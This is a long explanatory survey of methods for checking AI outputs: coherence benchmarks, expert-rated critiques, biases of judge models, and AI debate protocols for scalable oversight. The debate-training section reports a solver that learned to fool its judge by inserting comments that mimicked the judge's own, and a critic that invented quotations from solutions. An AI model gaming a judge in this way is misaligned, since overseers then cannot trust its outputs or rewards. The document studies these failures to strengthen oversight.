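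Consistent answers can all be wrong. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that ignores its input and gives every permitted answer the same probability. It scores 89.4 out of 100 for coherence, higher than any of the 21 real models tested, which score between 56.5 and 83.9. But its accuracy is 39.8%, the same as guessing.

JevBench tests small models that read a short text, such as a customer's message, and assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers. It has 50 constraints in five groups. The uniform model, which gives every answer the same probability, satisfies every constraint in four of the groups. These cover rewording a question, asking it alongside different questions, ordering claims by logical strength, and adding or removing options. Rewording a question can't change the uniform model's answers because they never depend on what the question means.

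The remaining group tests whether probabilities add up properly. The uniform model correctly gives 1/2 to a claim and 1/2 to its negation. But given four options, it assigns 1/4 to each, so if two of them are merged, the merged option should get 1/2. Instead, the model assigns 1/3 to each of the three resulting options. It satisfies 8 of the 17 constraints in this group, or 47.1%, and its average over the five groups is (4 × 100 + 47.1)/5 = 89.4.

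A model that gives a random probability for each question scores only 34.5 in JevBench, because it answers related questions independently. A random baseline therefore wouldn't have exposed the problem.

The real models' scores also show that a more accurate model can score lower for coherence. OneJev-4B, the most accurate, answered 89.2% of questions correctly, but its coherence score of 72.5 was below the 75.9 of Von 1.3, which answered 72.2% correctly.

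Using several kinds of check makes some empty strategies easier to catch. The table shows how three of these strategies would do on the constraints for the hospital's software.

| Strategy | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | P(A) ≥ P(A and B) | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 50% to everything | Passes | Passes | Fails, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 |
| Answer 100% to everything | Fails | Passes | Passes |
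| Be certain of one false but consistent story | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The product rule may have tracked accuracy well in the forecasting study partly because a forecaster can't satisfy it by staying near 50%. But no set of coherence checks can catch a false story that is consistent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Copies of one model share the same training, so they could all wrongly answer that the software is safe and still give coherent answers to related questions.

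An overseer can partly make up for this by changing the facts as well as the questions. A copy of the model that reads that the software missed a tenth of strokes in a trial should give a lower probability that the software is safe than a copy that doesn't. A model that ignores its input would fail this test, but a model whose initial probability is wrong could still pass.

### Separating wording from belief

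Some violations depend on how the question is asked. One way JevBench negates a question is by asking, "Is it false that the answer to the following question is yes?" The model's probabilities for this question and the original summed to within 0.05 of 1 in only 7% of tests, compared with 42% for more natural negations. In 87% of the failures with the awkward wording, the two probabilities were both above one half or both below it. Models may often have missed the negation, in which case the failures are weak evidence of how they would answer a clearer question.

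Irrelevant information can also cause violations. When Andrews and Sarkar added details irrelevant to stock returns to their prompts, incoherence could rise tenfold. It also rose when they added a potentially relevant news headline about the company. This is a concern for checks on long reports, which contain many details that are irrelevant to any given question.

How a study measures confidence also matters. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, asked a Qwen model two-step questions, such as who founded the town where an author was born. They compared its confidence on the full question with its confidence after they supplied the answer to the first step. Supplying that answer makes the question easier, so confidence shouldn't fall.

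When they measured confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how often the answers agreed, it fell on 31% of the questions. When the model rated its own answers instead, confidence fell on only 4.9%, but the model rated nearly every answer as almost certain to be right, which left little room for a fall. This overconfidence violated a different constraint, that the probabilities of all the different answers to a question should add up to 1. When the model stated its confidence as a number, the total differed from 1 by an average of 5.1.

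Matta and colleagues note that a violation can come either from incoherent beliefs or from a measure that doesn't reflect the model's beliefs. An overseer can get some idea of which is responsible by first asking the same question several times and in different words. If the answers for A range from 0.5 to 0.8, a total of 1.2 for A and not-A may be noise. Such noise would still be a reason not to rely on any single answer.

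Some evidence suggests that models' internal probabilities are more coherent than the answers they write. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimated probabilities from the internal activity of 12 models, for simple claims about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Few sets of probabilities were exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment needed to make them so was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. They used a version of probability that allows a claim to be neither true nor false, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the betting results.

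They also looked at how stable each belief was when the model assumed other claims it found plausible. A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then less stable, because its confidence drops when it takes the claim about Sweden as given. Among equally probable beliefs, the less stable ones shifted more on average when someone challenged them in conversation, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject.

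Someone checking the hospital memo could try something similar without access to the model's internals. They could ask the model how likely the software is to be safe given other claims the model accepts, taken one at a time. If one claim sharply lowers the probability, the memo should address that claim.

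## Judging whether an objection is sound

Some of the objections these checks produce are wrong. Suppose one checker objects that the hospital memo contradicts itself, because it dismisses forecasts in M1 and cites them in M2. Another objects that M1 removes the reason to believe M3. The first objection is wrong, because M1 and M2 can both be true, but the second is right. Since the two objections point to the same sentences and would read much alike, an overseer who refutes the first may also dismiss the second.

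### A collection of rated objections

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is a collection of critiques with expert ratings. Each critique attacks a position text, usually an argument about philosophy, decision theory, AI safety or politics. Cooper and colleagues based the collection on their proposal that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. They add that a critique is easier to rate in context, because the context shows what the writer has already conceded, and that rating one quality at a time can be easier.

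Cooper and colleagues' 2025 paper describes 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. By the August 2026 release, they had 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

Many of the positions in the paper come from books, blogs, magazines and philosophy coursework. Models wrote about half of the critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated a large number, had their best judge models rate them, and picked from those with conflicting ratings. They also added some that the judges rated highly, including some that didn't deserve it. The model-written critiques are probably harder to judge than a random sample because of this selection.

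### The seven ratings

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 in seven ways. For a short position and critique, this takes about 5 to 15 minutes.

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what the critique argues |
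| Dead weight | How much of the critique adds nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one issue |
| Overall | How good the critique is, starting from centrality × strength |

Suppose two independent reasons support a conclusion, and each has a 50% chance of holding, so the conclusion has a 75% chance. Refuting one reason lowers this to 50%, a drop of a third, so a critique of that reason has a centrality of about 1/3. If the reasons were linked, meaning the conclusion needed both, the centrality would be 1.

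Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Adding a bad argument to a good critique usually leaves this product unchanged but lowers the correctness rating. If the position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, which protects writers from critics who misread them.

Some results of the earlier checks would get low ratings under LMCA. GPT-5 found many real inconsistencies in research papers, but none changed a paper's conclusions, so their centrality would be near 0. A critique that merely calls a plausible claim unjustified gets a low strength rating. "The memo never shows that the software is accurate" would score lower than the same objection with evidence that such software misses strokes. LMCA measures how far a critique refutes a position, but an overseer might value the version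 without evidence almost as much, since it shows what to investigate.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the collection tries to refute the view that statements about what is the case never entail a statement about what ought to be. In slightly different words, its argument is:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
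3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The position describes both premises as purely factual. Two critiques accept that the argument is valid but object that one of its premises already contains an "ought". One critique finds the "ought" in premise 1 and the other finds it in premise 2.

The critique of premise 1 fails. The premise is about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it can be true whatever Bertie ought to do, just as "she believes the moon is made of cheese" can be true whatever the moon is made of. The critique of premise 2 succeeds. If all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim that the argument depends on.

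Three experts rated both critiques. The table also gives Claude Opus 4's ratings of the weak one.

| Rating | Weak critique, experts | Weak critique, Opus 4 | Sound critique, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Overall | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1 |

Opus 4 nearly got the right answer. It noted that premise 1 is "grammatically descriptive" because it describes what someone believes, but then decided that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim through the content of the belief. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict after little reasoning. Showing the model examples of rated critiques made it reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

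### How far the experts agree

Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and three colleagues each rated more than a hundred of the same ones. The next table shows how far each colleague's ratings, and GPT-5's, were from Cooper's first ratings. Each figure is a weighted average of the differences on the 0-to-1 scale, with half the weight on the overall rating.

| Colleague | Critiques in common | Colleague's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
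|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

In a separate test, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours. Each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by a mean of 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and 0.058 to 0.069 after it. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.169. The raters' own scores are part of that average, which brings them closer to it, so the comparison with Cooper's ratings is better evidence that people agreed with one another more than GPT-5 agreed with them.

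Most large disagreements between raters came from different readings of a text and disappeared once someone pointed out the other reading, but three remained. In one, the position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have taken that right into account, in which case the critique adds little.

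### Relying on one main rater

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the August 2026 release. For many critiques, agreeing with the experts therefore means agreeing only with Cooper.

In the test with 52 critiques, Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the group's final average, near the top of the range. Cooper then double-checked most of them before seeing anyone else's, and the distance fell to 0.077. The comparison is a little unfair to Cooper, who didn't know which critiques were in the test and had rated many of them under earlier versions of the instructions. But it suggests that a first rating contains a lot of noise and a second look removes much of it.

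Double-checking can also introduce a bias. Across the whole collection, Cooper reviewed the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest judge models. This catches rating mistakes that the models didn't make but tends to miss the ones they shared, so it may make models look slightly better than they are.

Cooper, Oesterheld, Kastner and Nguyen all work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and may share assumptions that philosophers elsewhere would reject. Adding raters from the same group wouldn't correct for this. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results, particularly for critiques that appeal to intuition. The ratings also don't measure specialist knowledge, and someone who rates objections to the hospital memo needs to know something about radiology.

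### How well models rate objections

The 2025 paper mainly tests whether models can tell which of two critiques of the same position is better. If experts rate the critiques 0.9 and 0.2, a model that ranks them in the wrong order gets a loss of 0.7, and one that rates them equally gets a loss of 0.35. Random ratings gave an average loss of 0.173. GPT-5 did best, with a loss of 0.080, while the weakest models did no better than chance.

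Absolute ratings were much worse. Only a few leading models had a lower squared error than giving every critique the collection's average rating of just over 0.3. Reasoning before answering made little difference. It reduced the loss of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are within the margin of error.

Newer results come from the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, while ACCoRD, the test of consistency between answers, and DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, make up 20% each. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6 out of 100, give or take 2.1. Cooper and colleagues found that scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so newer models may well have overtaken Opus 5.

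A perfect judge wouldn't score 100 on the index, because the human ratings are noisy. The researchers estimate from the agreement between experts that the best possible ratings would score about 85 on LMCA. With 100 on the other two tests, the maximum index score would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

The index probably overstates how well models rate objections. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions in the DTBench part of the index correctly. If Opus 5 also scored 98 on that part, its weighted average on LMCA and ACCoRD would be about 67.

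The LMCA score also doesn't penalize a model for rating every critique too high by the same amount. The score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores. Adding 0.2 to every rating doesn't change that correlation. But an overseer who investigated every objection rated above 0.5 would then waste a lot of time on weak ones.

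### Judges that accept too many objections

There is good evidence that models can accept too many objections. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models attack definitions of 20 everyday concepts. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then rated 60 of Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60%.

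Everyone agreed that a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game is a counterexample to "a game is an activity done for fun". But Opus accepted a counterexample that assumed children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game, and four of the five people didn't. Opus appealed to the authority of developmental psychologists and game theorists, which would earn a critique no credit for strength in LMCA.

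In the published figures, five people each judged 60 counterexamples, giving 300 human verdicts. Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected in 96 cases, and rejected one that the person accepted in 12. So Opus accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that a person accepted and about 47% of those that a person rejected.

A judge with these rates is much more useful when most objections are sound. If half are sound, about 65% of the objections it accepts will be sound, compared with about 17% if only one in ten is sound. Sound objections are likely to be that rare once a writer has fixed the obvious problems. In chains of 50 rounds with a mixture of models, Opus judged 48% of the first counterexamples valid but only 9% of the last.

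The models in those chains repaired the definition after every counterexample, whether or not it was sound. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but by Opus's own ratings its accuracy stopped improving after two rounds. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that some repairs addressed problems that didn't exist. A report could get worse in the same way if its writer had to answer every objection from a checker.

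People also disagreed with one another about the counterexamples, with pairs of people giving the same verdict on 57% to 78% of them. After correcting for chance, Opus agreed with the majority about as well as people agreed with one another. This suggests that Opus can often tell better objections from worse ones but sets its threshold for accepting them too low. An overseer could compensate by having people rate a sample of objections and raising the threshold to match their ratings.

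### Fluent critiques and a trained judge

A well-written objection can seem sound even when it isn't. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes tests of Qwen 3.6-27B, a small open model, on LMCA. In one test set, an expert had rated 100 critiques 0.1 or lower. Models wrote 58 of these and people wrote 42. Qwen scored 29% of these model-written critiques 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the human-written ones.

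Models' confident, polished style may have misled Qwen. The way the researchers collected LMCA may also explain the difference, since they deliberately included some model-written critiques that judge models had wrongly rated highly. That selection was fairly weak, though, and they didn't choose critiques specifically to fool Qwen. The percentages represent only about 17 and 4 critiques, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

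The researchers then trained Qwen on the expert ratings. Qwen answers with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first, and its score is the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities. The researchers trained it to match a bell curve around the expert's rating, which penalizes small errors less than large ones. Training directly on the average would have let Qwen represent a middling rating by splitting the probability between the top and bottom of the scale.

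After training, Qwen gave none of the 100 worthless critiques a score of 0.9 or more. It also got better at ranking critiques of the same position, which harsher scoring alone would not explain. Its ranking error fell on all five splits of the data into training and test sets, closing about half the gap with Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the error was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three passes through the data and 0.053 after twelve. That training used only 262 rated critiques, so a few hundred careful ratings can improve a judge considerably.

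To check whether Qwen had only learned to recognise a style, the researchers rewrote the critiques in different words. The trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one, and both gave the rewritten critiques almost the same ratings as the originals. With Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions. The researchers suspect they stopped training too early. On another division, where the trained model already did better than the untrained one, longer training lowered its error on the translations from 0.084 to 0.055.

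These results rule out memorised wording as the main explanation. They don't show that Qwen follows the reasoning, because a rewritten critique can keep superficial features such as a confident tone or the name of a well-known fallacy.

The researchers hope to use such judges to train models to write better arguments, but they expect reward hacking to be "a major challenge". Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its trainers intended. None of these tests measures that risk directly. LMCA includes critiques that fooled other judges, but nobody had trained a model to find Qwen's weaknesses.

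### Broken reasoning and emotional language

A judge that has the right answer may overlook bad reasoning that leads to it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, as part of their comparison of 15 judges. They used 500 questions in mathematics and science, each with two correct answers, one of which was clearer. They then gave the judge a version in which the clearer answer had broken reasoning but still reached the right result, so the judge should now prefer the other answer. A typical fault is arguing that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits.

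Eight of the judges were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. They generally detected the fault, and the median model lowered its probability for the broken answer by 0.83. This task is easier than rating the critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument, because the judge gets a sound answer alongside the broken one and the subject has definite rules.

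Tone had a much larger effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language models from 2026 were at least as sensitive to tone as those from 2024, although they had almost stopped favouring an answer because of its position. The rewriting may also have made the better answers less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were reasonable.

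An angry but sound objection may therefore get less credit than it deserves. It might help to have a model restate every objection in neutral language before the judge rates it. Qwen's ratings stayed stable when critiques were rewritten, which suggests that restating them needn't distort the judgment, though nobody has tested the two steps together.

### Ruling for one side when the evidence is mixed

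Opus 4 identified the fact that should have settled the Aunt Dahlia case but ruled the other way. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studies a related failure in fact-checking. A judge reads a claim and the evidence, then answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. For the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, the evidence refutes it for healthy people but adds a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three model judges still answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

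Xu tested four individual judges on 150 claims that a standard dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. Each judge chose one side for between 21% and 48% of the claims, although the instructions explained the "conflicting" label in detail, told them not to pick a side in such cases and gave three examples. The panel chose one side for 19%.

Xu then asked the judges, in a new conversation, whether there was substantial evidence on both sides. Two judges' answers met the study's standards for a valid test. These two reported a conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had wrongly picked a side, but in fewer than 12% of the cases where picking a side was right. They could often identify the conflict when asked about it directly, but it hadn't determined their verdict.

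Some of the dataset's labels may be wrong, since nobody has independently confirmed the ones for conflicting evidence. The judges also picked a side about as often when the evidence was insufficient as when it conflicted, so the problem seems to be a general tendency not to leave questions open.

The second question takes an overseer little extra work. Before asking a judge whether an objection to the hospital memo succeeds, the overseer can ask a fresh copy of the judge to list the points for and against the objection. If the list has a serious point on each side and the judge still gives a confident verdict, a person should read the objection.

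## Debate between two models

In a debate, one model defends an argument, another attacks it, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which side wins. The judge can read the defender's reply to an objection instead of having to work out what the reply could be. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

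### Following a dispute down to one step

Suppose a critic objects that the software in the hospital memo isn't accurate enough to be safe. The defender cites a trial in which the software caught 98% of urgent cases. The critic accepts the figure but says the trial left out strokes, and the defender replies that it included 200 stroke patients. The judge can settle the dispute by checking the trial's list of patients, without reading the rest of the memo or knowing much about radiology.

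Debate can save the judge a lot of reading. If every claim rests on four others, an argument five levels deep has 4⁵, or 1,024, claims at the bottom. A debate follows a single path down, so the judge examines only one of those claims. If the main claim is false and each step is valid, at least one supporting claim must be false at every level. A critic who always picks a false one will end at a false claim that the judge can recognise.

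*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2018 proposal came with a proof that a judge with limited computing power can reach correct verdicts on problems far too complex for it to solve. These problems include every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the false claim.

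### Cross-examination

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates that OpenAI ran between people in late 2019. The debaters argued over physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate.

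Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand questions, changed the subject and repeated their best point in new words. When the researchers limited each round to one disputed claim, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity instead. The memo's defender could do the same by calling the software "accurate", then replying that the word referred only to fractures when the critic showed that the software missed strokes.

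Cross-examination makes this harder by letting the critic question a copy of the defender saved when it made the claim, without the later debate in its context. The critic might ask whether "accurate" covers strokes. If the copy answers yes, the critic can quote and attack that answer. If it answers no, the memo gives no evidence that the software is safe for stroke patients. If the copy's answer conflicts with what the defender says later, the critic can show the judge the contradiction.

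Saving a copy of a model is easy, but human debaters can only approximate this, for example by debating in teams of two. The rules let a critic ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. This could be unfair to an honest debater, because if each answer had an independent 5% chance of containing a slip, there would be a 40% chance of a slip in at least one of ten answers.

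A debater can also mislead a judge with claims that are each true. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano added a rule that lets the opponent dispute the step from the claims to the conclusion. A critic of the memo would need this rule to use M1 against the step from M2 to M3.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano then found a problem they couldn't fix, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but in which neither can find the error.

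The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has none, and splits this into the claims that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without making progress on finding the factors, which is far harder than showing that they exist. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and nearly all the resulting claims will be true.

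A judge might reject that argument because the fast test has a much simpler proof. Barnes and Christiano had more trouble with the physics puzzles, where dishonest debaters could use a general recipe. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true, then assumes it, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand. The argument almost certainly contains a false claim, but even the debater who built it doesn't know where.

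The judge can't distrust every long argument, because some honest ones are long too. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 necessary steps, all correct, and an obfuscated one has 999 correct steps and one error. In both cases, one debater defends the argument and the other says that it probably contains an error. A judge who checks 50 random steps of the obfuscated argument has a 5% chance of finding the error.

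Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search or so robust that it would take many errors to overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. Years of experience might give a radiologist good reason to be 90% sure a product is unsafe, but the radiologist might be unable to turn that experience into steps a hospital manager could check.

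### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the error. A prover defends an answer, and an estimator only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. The prover gets a small reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
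2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into parts, with an agreed rule for combining their answers.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false parts.
4. The protocol draws one combination using those probabilities and applies the rule. If the result differs from the earlier estimate in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the size of the difference and the estimator loses it. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses and the estimator gains.
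5. The prover chooses a part whose probability it wants to dispute, and the process repeats from step 2 for that part.
6. At the last level, a person judges one small claim, and the protocol compares the estimator's probability with that judgment.

Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or the person's judgment.

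To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose a false claim depends on ten parts, all of which must be true. One part is false, but neither side knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each part a probability of 90%, because exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent, because every combination the protocol draws contains a false part. The prover picks a part and says 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 if the part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. In the original form of debate, the honest side would have to guess the false part, with a one-in-ten chance of success at each level.

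The researchers prove that, averaged over many questions, a dishonest prover does badly against an estimator with somewhat more computing power. This doesn't guarantee the right result on any particular question. The known bound on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra part, so the prover can't split a claim into very many parts at once.

An honest prover needs more favourable conditions. It has to be able to answer every part correctly, the person's judgments have to be right, and the split has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the combined answer must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument:

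| How the conclusion depends on its parts | Lowest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| Convergent, with n true parts, any one of which is enough | 1 |
| A majority of studies, when two thirds support the conclusion | 4 |
| Linked, with n true parts, all of which are needed | n |

Overturning the majority would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones. If each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong, the chance of overturning the result could be as high as 4 × 25%, or 100%, because in the worst case enough errors always occur together. In an argument with n linked parts, a 1/n chance of error in each could mean that exactly one is always wrong.

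Without stability, the protocol can reject true arguments. Suppose an argument has a hundred linked parts, all true, but a dishonest estimator gives each a probability of 99%, again claiming that exactly one is false. The prover can show that any one estimate is too low, but gains only 0.01 by doing so. The protocol can't reliably distinguish this true argument from an obfuscated false one, so it rejects both.

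That is a safe mistake if the alternative is accepting a dangerous plan, but it makes the protocol a poor fit for arguments such as mathematical proofs, in which one error can invalidate the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

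### The October 2026 protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. The defender splits a claim into parts and states whether each is true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, the defender loses. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random and the debate continues with that part, so the opponent never has to know which part is false.

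Suppose the defender says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and that a majority is enough. If a majority doesn't support it, the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the defender instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority. The opponent would have to check all 50, so it objects that the argument is too sensitive.

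For other arguments, the opponent gives each part a weight. It makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible, while giving every group of parts whose errors would overturn the conclusion a total weight of at least 1. This is a fractional version of the hitting sets used to repair contradictory texts. The smallest possible sum equals ρ, so if the errors would overturn the conclusion, the opponent can find one with probability at least 1/ρ by picking a part at random in proportion to its weight.

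Over d levels, this probability is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false main claim, and 200 debates have about a 96% chance. If each claim had 99 parts, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 970,299 judgments.

The new guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Honesty is also each side's best strategy no matter what the other does, which should make training easier. The earlier protocol guarantees only that a good estimator exists for each particular prover, so training has to find one that suits the current prover.

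Li and colleagues also prove that their method is close to the best possible. Any protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts needs on the order of ρᵈ verdicts. If a report's conclusion depends on 60 linked claims, ρ is 60, and no such protocol can do much better than checking them all. This limit matters when nobody can see where the error is, but a critic who has noticed that the memo's costs add up to 11 million can point to the sum.

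### Helping weak judges label answers

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simple form of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model answered the problem and defended its answer. Another copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the first model defends its answer without a critic.

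The table shows how many points debate added to the judge's score, which is the average of its F1 for correct and incorrect answers. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
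| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what it had read. With only five pairings, these explanations are hard to separate from the general ability of the models. The result also depends on the prompt, since a simpler one reduced the gain for Qwen3.5-122B to 7.3 points.

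When debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. Leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in these pairings, so an overseer who wants one verdict per answer could stop after a single critique.

### Training through debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the critic to win, which Elasky and colleagues did not do. They trained one model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve difficult mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as a fixed judge and voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to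 measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by adding comments that looked like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as rewards rose.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The higher peak is a modest gain. Avoiding the later decline matters more when there is no answer key, because the overseer can't tell when to stop training.

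These results depended on restricting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with limits, the critic rarely conceded by the end of training, although one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. They note that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier problems, accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

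In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then learned to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver rebut the critic kept the judge more reliable and brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge. So rebuttals may be useful during training, even if they add little when the goal is to label one answer.

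The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was correct. An overseer who reads the hospital memo has to judge whether the reasoning is sound, which this experiment didn't test.

### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The human experiments had 507 participants across five conditions. About half the participants in each condition started with a false belief about the general topic.

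The table shows the share of correct choices for people and for some of the models.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
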